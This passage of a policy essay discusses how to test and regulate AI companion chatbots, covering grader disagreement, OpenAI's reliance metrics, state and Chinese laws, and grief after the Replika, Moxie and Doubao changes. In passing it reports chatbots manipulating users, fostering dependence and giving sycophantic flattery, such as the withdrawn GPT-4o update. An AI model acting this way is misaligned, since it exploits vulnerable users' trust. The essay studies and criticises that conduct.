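Suppose a chatbot sets a boundary in an ordinary conversation and gives a neutral reply under pressure. The Claude grader scores the first reply 0 and the second 1, which counts as a rise, while the GPT grader scores both as 1, which counts as no change. In 24 planned comparisons, each between one kind of pressure and the control, the two graders' scores led to different conclusions in ten, and in seven of those one grader's scores rose while the other's fell. Such a test can show which of two chatbots encourages attachment more, but it cannot support a legal pass mark of, say, 0.5, because the average control conversation would pass with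 one grader and fail with the other.

Singh and colleagues had no human raters for comparison. Studies that compared AI graders with people have had mixed results. They often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The grader that Liao and colleagues chose reached 0.95. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) found only 0.59 between one human's first labels and the most common label from 20 AI graders.

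Ren and colleagues gave their graders a harder task than Liao and colleagues did, whose grader looked for a single known harm in a conversation designed to provoke it. Ren and colleagues' graders had to sort 2,123 real conversations with the companion app Replika into nine categories, and many of the conversations were chosen because smaller models had disagreed about them. Individual graders' accuracy ranged from 26% to 86%, and most did poorly on manipulation and raised false alarms about harmless chats. About 48% of the conversations were sexual, which is easier to recognise, so the overall accuracy overstates how well these graders would detect emotional pressure. The human labeller also revised the labels after seeing the graders' answers, which probably raised the graders' scores.

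### Testing the product people use

A companion app's character, memory and filters can change how its underlying model behaves. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) therefore compared companion apps with general chatbots under identical conditions, using simulated users in a suicidal crisis. The companion apps averaged 15.1 warning signs per trial, compared with 5.0 for the general chatbots. A company that tests only the model it licenses could miss that difference.

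Human testers can also notice things that a transcript leaves out, such as a toy's pleading voice or a notification that arrives the next morning. But human testing is slow and expensive, so testers usually run too few conversations to detect a rare fault. They may also behave differently from real users, since an adult posing as a nine-year-old tends to ask about knives sooner than a real child would.

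Neither kind of test shows what happens to the user. *From Reliance to Overreliance* examined participants' own chats with their AI companions. One participant was sad to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". A grader that scores only the chatbot's replies would miss that sentence.

### What OpenAI measures

Operators can see far more real conversations than any outside researcher can. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment", as Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports. With more than 800 million weekly users, that was at least 1.2 million people. DIGIT adds that such signs appeared in 0.03% of messages, or about one in 3,300.

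These figures depend on what OpenAI chose to count, and they leave out people who are attached to the chatbot but never write about it. They do not show how many users neglected friends or work, and outsiders cannot recalculate them. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) calls OpenAI's self-regulation on unhealthy relationships with chatbots world-leading but says it offers little accountability or transparency.

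OpenAI also tests for emotional reliance. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that AI graders check whether a reply breaks the company's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment. The test conversations are deliberately difficult, typically very long ones that already contain bad replies from earlier models. According to the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the standard ChatGPT model from August 2025 passed 68.8% of the time, its October replacement 98.6%, and the next version, in November, 94.5%. The failure rate on these hard cases therefore rose from 1.4% to 5.5% in about six weeks, so an operator has to repeat the test with each update.

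OpenAI also compared versions in live use by giving some users the new model while others kept the old one. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a version that reasons before it answers, did slightly worse than its predecessor on the hard test but better in live use, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the live result. The hard test measures how a model replies once a conversation has already gone wrong, while the live comparison measures how often bad replies reach users. OpenAI published whether the live rates rose or fell but not the rates themselves, which a regulator would most need.

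### What each law asks an operator to show

New York's law sets the strictest standard. In the text published by the New York State Senate, a feature is unsafe if it produces a forbidden output "at any point" during an interaction. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports the Future of Privacy Forum's concern that a single unexpected reply could make an operator liable. The Forum gives the example "I'm proud of you for telling me that", which might be encouragement or forbidden flattery. An operator could argue that the law bans "design features", and that one stray sentence in a million replies is an accident. Courts have not yet decided. On the strict reading, good test results would be no defence, though they might lead the attorney general to pursue other operators first.

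California asks for "reasonable measures" and evidence of a sound process. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator's pre-release risk assessment must summarise its tests for each kind of harm and cite the public benchmarks it consulted. If the operator used only public benchmarks, it must explain why. This rule is sensible because a company can train its model on published test messages. The independent auditor later reports, under penalty of perjury, whether the operator followed its own policies and how it tested its safeguards. The attorney general receives a summary and can demand the full report only for cause.

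Neither the assessment nor the audit sets a maximum failure rate. A Californian operator could follow careful procedures and still run a chatbot that often fails with lonely children. A court would then have to decide whether the operator's measures had been reasonable. But the audit gives the operator a reason to look for failures, while in New York a record of known failures could help the prosecution.

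The European proposal combines assessment before release with monitoring afterwards. Roeingh imagines a companion that recalls a child was lonely yesterday, tells her it missed her and promises always to be there. Each message may look harmless on its own, but over months they may lead her to rely on the companion instead of people. Monitoring therefore matters more than assessment, and it has to track how users are doing as well as what the chatbot says.

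In China, operators file an assessment that covers eight areas, including crisis response and complaints, according to Just Security. It reflects dependence only indirectly, through data such as hours of use. Those data can mislead, since a man who chats all afternoon may be well and a girl who talks to her companion for only twenty minutes a night may have stopped calling her only friend. Operators must file again after adding features or making a major technical change, and provincial regulators review the reports every year. New York's law doesn't require regular reports.

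### How many clean trials are enough

No test can prove that a chatbot will never break a rule. It can only show that violations are probably rarer than some rate. If each trial has an independent chance *p* of a violation, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*

A tester who has seen no violations in *n* trials can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. For example, the wellness app Flourish answered 200 goodbyes in the Harvard audit without manipulating the user, which is consistent with a true rate as high as 1.5%. The table applies such bounds to an operator that sends a million replies a day.

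| Trials without a violation | 95% upper bound on the rate | Violations a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a chatbot violates a limit in fewer than 1 in 10,000 replies takes about 30,000 trials without a violation. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a chatbot that sends a million replies a day would still produce 100 violations daily. Someone who receives 50 replies a day would have an 84% chance of seeing at least one violation within a year. If New York counts every violation, an operator whose chatbot passed such a test could still be breaking the law every day.

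Good systems can also fail the test. A chatbot with a true violation rate of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the permitted rate, would produce at least one violation in 30,000 trials about a quarter of the time. The tester would then need about 47,000 trials in total, with no second violation, to support the same claim.

The trials also have to be independent. If a tester writes 300 messages and rewords each a hundred times, and the rewordings succeed or fail together, the 30,000 trials count as only 300 and the bound is 1%. If the grader catches only 80% of violations, the tester needs 37,500 apparently clean trials to match 30,000 perfectly graded ones. If the grader also raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless replies, people will have to read about 375 of them to confirm that nothing was wrong. Finally, the bound applies only to the kind of conversation tested, so clean replies to cheerful students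 are little evidence of how the chatbot answers Ray.

### What an operator could reasonably be asked for

A large operator can afford to run tens of thousands of simulated conversations before each major update, though demanding proof that violations never happen would be unreasonable. It should test the whole product, with its characters and memory switched on, and include conversations of a hundred exchanges or more. The simulated users should include children and bereaved or confused adults. For each limit, the operator should publish the number of trials, the number of violations and the upper bound on the violation rate. An auditor should hold back some test messages so that the company cannot train on them.

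AI graders can do most of the work of reading conversations if people check a random sample of their decisions, including replies that they passed. The operator should report the graders' error rates separately for each limit, because a grader that is good at spotting sexual content may be bad at spotting guilt-tripping. For memory, time limits and notifications, a regulator should ask for software records instead, because a single inspection can settle whether the system keeps to these limits, which reading thousands of conversations could not do.

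After release, the operator should have independent reviewers read a random sample of real conversations, with names removed, and should publish the rate of violations they find. It should also report how quickly it fixed each fault, which would help New York's attorney general distinguish fairly between a company that let a known problem continue and one that found and corrected an isolated violation. A start-up with 5,000 users could run a smaller version of this programme, using shared test messages and graders that a public body maintains.

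### What a trial of dependence would need

None of this evidence would show whether a limit prevents dependence. The best trials so far lasted four weeks, and some studies are far smaller. *Relic and Gumi* (Verì, 2026) describes a companion designed to suspend itself if its user showed signs of dependency. No such signs appeared in a month-long pilot, but it had only two participants, including Verì.

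A useful trial would run for at least six months and randomly assign people to an operator's ordinary companion or to a version with one added limit, such as never claiming to have feelings. Testing one limit at a time would show which ones work. At the start and every month, researchers would measure sleep, schoolwork or work, and time with other people, using more than participants' own reports. They would also ask whether people had tried to cut down and failed. A planned week without the companion would help distinguish people who miss it from those who cannot manage without it.

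The trial would have to be large. If 10% of people became dependent on the restricted version, and the ordinary version added one case for every 23 users, researchers would need nearly 900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The four-week trial of relationship-seeking models found a difference of that size in its looser signal of dependency. To allow for 30% dropping out, researchers would have to recruit about 2,500 people in all. They would also have to keep contacting those who stopped using the companion, since some will have lost interest and others will have left because it was harming them.

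Operators are well placed to run such a trial because they already give different versions to different users. Independent researchers should choose the measures in advance and publish the results whatever they are. Giving some existing adult users a restricted version exposes nobody to a new risk. In a trial with children in New York, researchers could compare only versions the law allows. To include people with dementia, researchers would need a representative's consent. They would also need a carer's observations, because participants may not remember how much they used the companion or what they stopped doing. Researchers would also have to plan for the end of the trial, when some participants may lose a companion they have come to depend on.

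## What the limits cost the people they protect

Researchers who end a trial can plan for the participants who will miss their companion. A government that restricts products already in use faces the same problem with far more people, few of whom expected the product to change. Restrictions can also affect new users, since a chatbot that isn't allowed to act as a friend may comfort a lonely person less.

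### Whether chatbots relieve loneliness

In experiments by Julian De Freitas and his colleagues, a short conversation with a companion chatbot reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a longer study, talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness repeatedly over a week. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) accuse companion apps of exploiting loneliness, but they cite De Freitas's research and accept that the apps may relieve it.

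The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone* describes a survey of 612 companion app users in mainland China. The more attached users were less lonely and reported higher wellbeing. A one-off survey can't show whether the apps relieved their loneliness, because people who are doing well may enjoy their companions more.

De Freitas's experiments, like the two-month study of a talking care robot, compared having a companion with not having one. The four-week trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues compared different versions of a chatbot, and the version made little difference to loneliness or wellbeing. A lonely man may gain from having something to talk to, yet gain nothing more if it says it loves him. He could therefore lose more if his companion were shut down than if it were made less affectionate. None of these experiments lasted longer than two months, and the year-long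 survey of Character.AI users, which pointed to lower wellbeing, could not establish the cause.

### Which comforts depend on the restricted features

De Freitas and his colleagues also found that feeling heard mattered more to the relief than how well the chatbot performed in general. A chatbot can make someone feel heard by replying to what she has said, without claiming to have feelings or promising to stay forever.

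Some users value more than that. The table draws on interviews in Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* and Fu's (2026) Associated Press report, *‘I still miss him’*.

| User | What the chatbot gave her | Limit most likely to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Song, 22, new to Chengdu and without friends her own age | Patient, experienced advice | Stated purpose |
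| Wang, who had few friends at school | Guidance late at night | Stated purpose, or limits on hours |
| Li, 24, a postgraduate | Reassurance from a character she had known for almost two years | Memory and social bonds |
| Chen, whose ex-boyfriend was out of reach | A copy of him to whom she could say what she had bottled up | Social bonds |
| Tang, who invents characters | Conversations that helped her to develop plots | Social bonds, if the rule has no exception for fiction |

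A rule against simulated love would have let Song and Wang keep most of what they valued, but not Li. Chen Yu, a researcher at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that when a companion closes, the things users want to preserve include "a sense of being remembered". If that is right, a strict limit on memory may take away more comfort than a limit on what the chatbot claims to feel. These accounts come from a few people journalists found after a closure, so they illustrate possible losses but don't show how common each one is.

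### Replika's missing feature

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority cited risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Luka then removed erotic role-play from the app in Italy and elsewhere.

Users came back to companions they had known for months or years and found them changed. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, quotes descriptions such as "cold" and "a different person". The name, account and past conversations remained, but many users had regarded the missing behaviour as part of who the companion was, so they felt that the companion had been replaced. They mourned, and some reported worse mental health.

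The Debrief's *She was and is pregnant with my babies* summarises a study of 29 people, aged 16 to 72, who used Replika's romantic partner mode. One man called his chatbot his wife and credited it with transforming his life. Some participants described emotional breakdowns after an update restricted the chatbot. Such a small sample of devoted users can't establish how common these breakdowns were, but the accounts show that a single restriction can badly hurt someone who has organised his life around a companion.

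In March 2023 Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before the change, but not for new users. Luka was trying to keep its customers, but it also found a workable way to distinguish users who had a bond to lose from those who had not yet formed one.

### Moxie's last conversations

Moxie was a robot about a foot tall, with the voice of a boy of about eight. The American company Embodied sold it to teach children social skills such as taking turns and managing their emotions. The robot depended on the company's servers, so when Embodied ran out of money at the end of 2024 and announced that it would close, parents had to tell their children that Moxie would stop talking. Videos on social media showed children sobbing and pleading for someone to save it.

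Embodied sent parents a letter to help them explain the robot's shutdown to their children. It also offered OpenMoxie, software that let families run the robot from their own computers, but most families lacked the skill to set it up.

In *I don't Want You to Die*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed 72 American adults a four-minute compilation of these videos and asked who was responsible. Participants most often blamed the company, though many also blamed parents, developers or the government. They split almost evenly on whether companies should have to keep such a robot working. Supporters wanted a final software update that would preserve basic functions without a server. Some opponents pointed out that a bankrupt company could not pay for this, and others thought the children would be better off without the robot. Some parents suggested phasing the robot out gradually and providing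 a counsellor.

The survey's participants were not from the affected families, and the researchers had chosen clips that showed distress, so the results are better evidence of public opinion than of how the children fared. No regulator caused the loss of Moxie, and its owners would have lost it under any law, which weakens the argument that leaving companions unregulated protects the people attached to them.

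Yang and colleagues also describe a four-year study of 19 families with reading robots. Eighteen families kept their robots after the children had outgrown them, and continued to charge and display them at home. A child whose robot works without a server can outgrow it at her own pace.

### China's July closures

The largest known loss of companions came in the summer of 2026, around when China's Interim Measures took effect. Three general-purpose chatbots had let users build characters with their own names, personalities and styles of speech. Tencent removed the feature from Yuanbao on 30 June. According to The Next Web (2026), ByteDance told Doubao users on 3 July that it would do the same on 15 July, and Alibaba told Qwen users on 4 July that their human-like characters would stop on 10 July. By these dates, Doubao users had twelve days' notice and Qwen users had six, though Just Security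 put the notice at ten days.

Doubao's users could read and copy their old conversations until 15 October, but Qwen's users lost access to theirs at shutdown. Nobody has published the number of people affected. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May, and it had more than 8 million characters at the last count, in 2024.

Some of the characters imitated dead relatives or partners. Just Security reports that users mourned these characters, which they had trained over years to speak in the person's voice. Such users may feel bereaved a second time when they lose the character on a date the company chose.

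The Star's *Beijing edict leaves Chinese with virtual lovers heartbroken* (2026) describes a Doubao user named Yan who said she had felt unable to go on living and compared the closure notice to being told when her lover would die. The Information interviewed a lonely 15-year-old in Shanghai who saw her companion as family, "even as a lover". China banned virtual partners for users like her, who were also among those an abrupt closure was likely to hurt most.

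The ban on virtual partners covers only minors, so the Measures did not require companies to take characters away from adults. Doubao attributed its closure to product adjustments, while state media linked such closures to the new rules. Some users suspected that ByteDance wanted to move them to its companion app Maoxiang, which sells a subscription for 25 yuan a month. The companies' motives are unclear, but a vague rule gave them a reason to close a feature that may have earned them little.

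Khan and Blagrove argue that losses of this kind have no close parallel in nature. They happen suddenly and to every user at once, with no illness or growing distance to prepare anyone. Users also get little sympathy, because other people don't see the loss as real.

### What users did next

*When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 89 discussions on the Chinese social network RedNote, with more than 3,400 comments and replies, from April to 10 August 2026. Some users kept their old accounts and waited for the character to return. Others copied its description and conversations into another app, or tried to rebuild it on their own computers. A few said goodbye, and some stopped using the company's products in protest. Volunteers shared export tools and helped strangers sort their records.

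Moving a companion to a new app often failed, partly because a different model given the same description writes differently. The new app may also store the old conversations but fail to retrieve the right one, or it may never send the first message of the day as the old app did. One user felt she had lost her lover a second time, but another found that the character still talked naturally and knew about earlier conversations. Users with little money or technical skill had fewer options, and one who was advised to rebuild the character at home replied that she had no computer.

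ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang. Sixth Tone reports that users could move their characters there, but The Next Web found no way to transfer a character's accumulated memory. Both accounts may be accurate, since a user can retype a character's description in a minute but not two years of conversation. Tang, who had used Doubao for her stories, gave up on Maoxiang because it had advertisements and its characters easily slipped out of role.

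No study has counted how many people moved to smaller apps. Just Security raised the concern that users might move, and Yuan and colleagues show that some did, but they studied only people who posted publicly. Maoxiang had about 3.9 million monthly users in June. If 1% of Doubao's users had kept a companion and moved to Maoxiang, its audience would have almost doubled. User figures for the autumn would therefore help show whether the closures reduced companion use or only shifted it to other apps.

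Chen had exchanged over 35,000 messages with the copy of her ex-boyfriend. She described her use as an addiction that made her cling to the past, so she had something to gain from stopping. But the abrupt closure caused her grief and did not end the habit. She joined a campaign, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid another platform for a new copy. She told Sixth Tone that she would gladly pay to have the original back.

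### What a company owes after inviting reliance

Lange argues that a company takes on duties by inviting people into these relationships. Besides the user and the companion, a companion app involves a company that decides how the companion behaves, can change it without anyone's consent, and can end it. In a friendship between two people, no outsider holds all three powers. If a friend turns cold, you can ask her why, and she has to answer for it. A Replika user who asked her companion why it had turned cold was asking something that had not made the decision. Luka, the company that had made it, was not part of the conversation. Lange calls the company's position "unilateral relationship revision power".

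That power isn't wrong in itself, since novelists have it over their characters. The duty arises when a company combines it with a design that encourages users to expect what they would expect from a personal relationship. Lange relies on the general principle that if you deliberately lead someone to form expectations, knowing that she will rely on them, you owe her something regarding them. A financial adviser who has spent months winning a client's confidence cannot drop her and say that he never formally promised anything. If he was following his firm's script, the firm is responsible too. Companion operators are in the firm's position when they give a chatbot a name, a memory and a manner that grows more intimate.

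One objection is that users know they are talking to software and have accepted terms that let the company change it. Lange replies that daily conversation creates users' expectations, so a contract clause does not cancel them. The design also works on people who know the companion is software.

Lange also makes a stronger but less convincing claim, that even an operator that gives notice and compensates its users does some wrong, because it has encouraged expectations of permanence that it cannot meet. Parents can dismiss a nanny whom their child loves, and few people think that hiring her was wrong. Lange answers that parents cannot rewrite the nanny's personality. That distinguishes her from Replika after its update, but not from Doubao's characters, which ended. The principle about reliance is enough to support duties of notice and help, whether or not the stronger claim holds.

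The duties are weaker when people befriend a general-purpose chatbot without the company inviting them to, though Lange thinks a company that foresees such use and permits it still has some. Doubao's maker had invited users to build companions, so it could hardly say it hadn't foreseen this use. No company has these duties for a companion that runs entirely on the user's own computer, because no company can revise it.

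Lange proposes that companies make only promises they will keep, submit major changes to independent review, and give users notice of a new personality and time to opt out. The last proposal needs an exception for cases like the flattering GPT-4o update, one of Lange's own examples. OpenAI was right to withdraw it suddenly, even if some users had grown fond of it.

### Weakening a bond early or ending it slowly

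Lange writes about companies, but a legislature that orders a change also acts from outside the relationship. The legislature should therefore apply a limit before a bond forms wherever it can. A new user who never hears a chatbot say "I love you" may miss some comfort but does not lose a partner. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people minded the end of each week's conversations more as the month went on, so delaying a limit even briefly may make it more painful.

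For people who already have a companion, how soon a limit takes effect should depend on the feature it restricts. An operator can stop guilt-tripping, hidden advertising and encouragement of self-harm on the first day, because no user has a legitimate interest in keeping them. Operators should take more care when restricting affection, memory or a familiar character.

Suppose a widower has talked for two years to a companion with his late wife's voice, and a new rule forbids it. A responsible operator would do roughly the following:

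- **Notice.** The company writes to him in its own name, three months ahead, with the date and the reason. His wife's voice should not deliver the news.
- **A gradual change.** The companion first stops claiming to be her, then changes its voice, and continues to talk with him about her.
- **His records.** He gets the recordings and conversations in a form that he can open without the app.
- **A human contact.** Someone trained in bereavement phones him before the voice changes and again afterwards, and he can name a relative whom the company should also tell.
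- **No profit from delay.** The company charges him nothing during these months, so it gains nothing by prolonging them.

Three months is a guess, and there is little direct evidence that a slow ending hurts less than a quick one. A companion that becomes less affectionate without explanation could feel like a wife losing interest, so he needs to know in advance what will change. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of five online communities, found that people's reactions depended partly on whom they held responsible and whether they thought the loss was final. If the voice will not return, the company should tell him plainly, or he may wait for it as some of Doubao's users did. The same study found that no major platform had deliberately designed an ending for its companions.

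China's Measures fall well short of this. According to Yuan and colleagues, operators must announce a closure in advance if they can, but the rules set no minimum notice period. Operators must let users copy their conversations, but the copies need not be in a format another app can read. The Measures do not require a gradual change, and they require operators to contact someone when a user is in danger, but not when a companion closes. Zhang (2026) argues in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void* that policymakers should also find ways to support people who turned to companions for comfort.

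Some cases need a different arrangement. A 15-year-old with a virtual boyfriend should not keep using the chatbot for another three months, but she could have two more weeks, with a counsellor to help her and a parent who knows what is happening. A person with dementia may forget the notice, so a carer has to manage the change and perhaps offer a substitute. A company like Embodied may have no money when it closes, so a regulator would have to require the offline software, or a reserve fund for the transition, before the robot goes on sale.

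### Whether the grief counts against the limits

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, opposes most strict limits. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* mainly argues that bans remove support available at any hour, when a shortage of mental health professionals affects more than 122 million people in the United States. ITIF thinks lawmakers exaggerate the danger when they compare chatbots with tobacco, because every cigarette is harmful, whereas chatbots differ greatly and a feature that harms one child may help another. It also argues that parents who know the child can adjust the settings better than a legislature can. ITIF would still require protocols for suicidal users and labels on paid content.

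ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* adds that vague duties lead companies to overcorrect. This has since happened in China, where the rules allowed adults to have virtual partners, but three of the country's largest technology companies still removed user-made characters from their main chatbots. ITIF writes mostly about children, but this argument is stronger for adults, who have no parent to switch a feature back on for them.

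ITIF is less persuasive on sycophancy. It treats users' preference for agreeable chatbots as a reason to keep them that way, but in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the replies people preferred also made them less willing to resolve a quarrel. Parental controls also do nothing to help grieving adults.

Supporters of strict limits can argue that if altering a product leaves people bereaved, the company should not have built it that way. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) treats companion bots as a public health problem and proposes that regulators approve them before sale, judging them by their effects instead of their makers' intentions. Bills that look like bans would then work as recalls of unsafe products. On this view, the distress in China is evidence that the companies had sold an unsafe product, and each month without a limit increases the number of people who will suffer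 when one is imposed.

That reply is right about timing, but it rules out too much if it treats grief alone as a defect, because people also grieve for dogs and for therapists who retire. The better complaint against Moxie is that its maker encouraged a child to rely on it as a friend, though it would stop working when the company's money ran out. The reply also offers nothing to people who are already attached. A manufacturer can recall a car with faulty brakes overnight, but people attached to a companion may be more like patients who depend on a sedative. Doctors usually lower the dose over weeks or months, even if nobody should have prescribed the drug.
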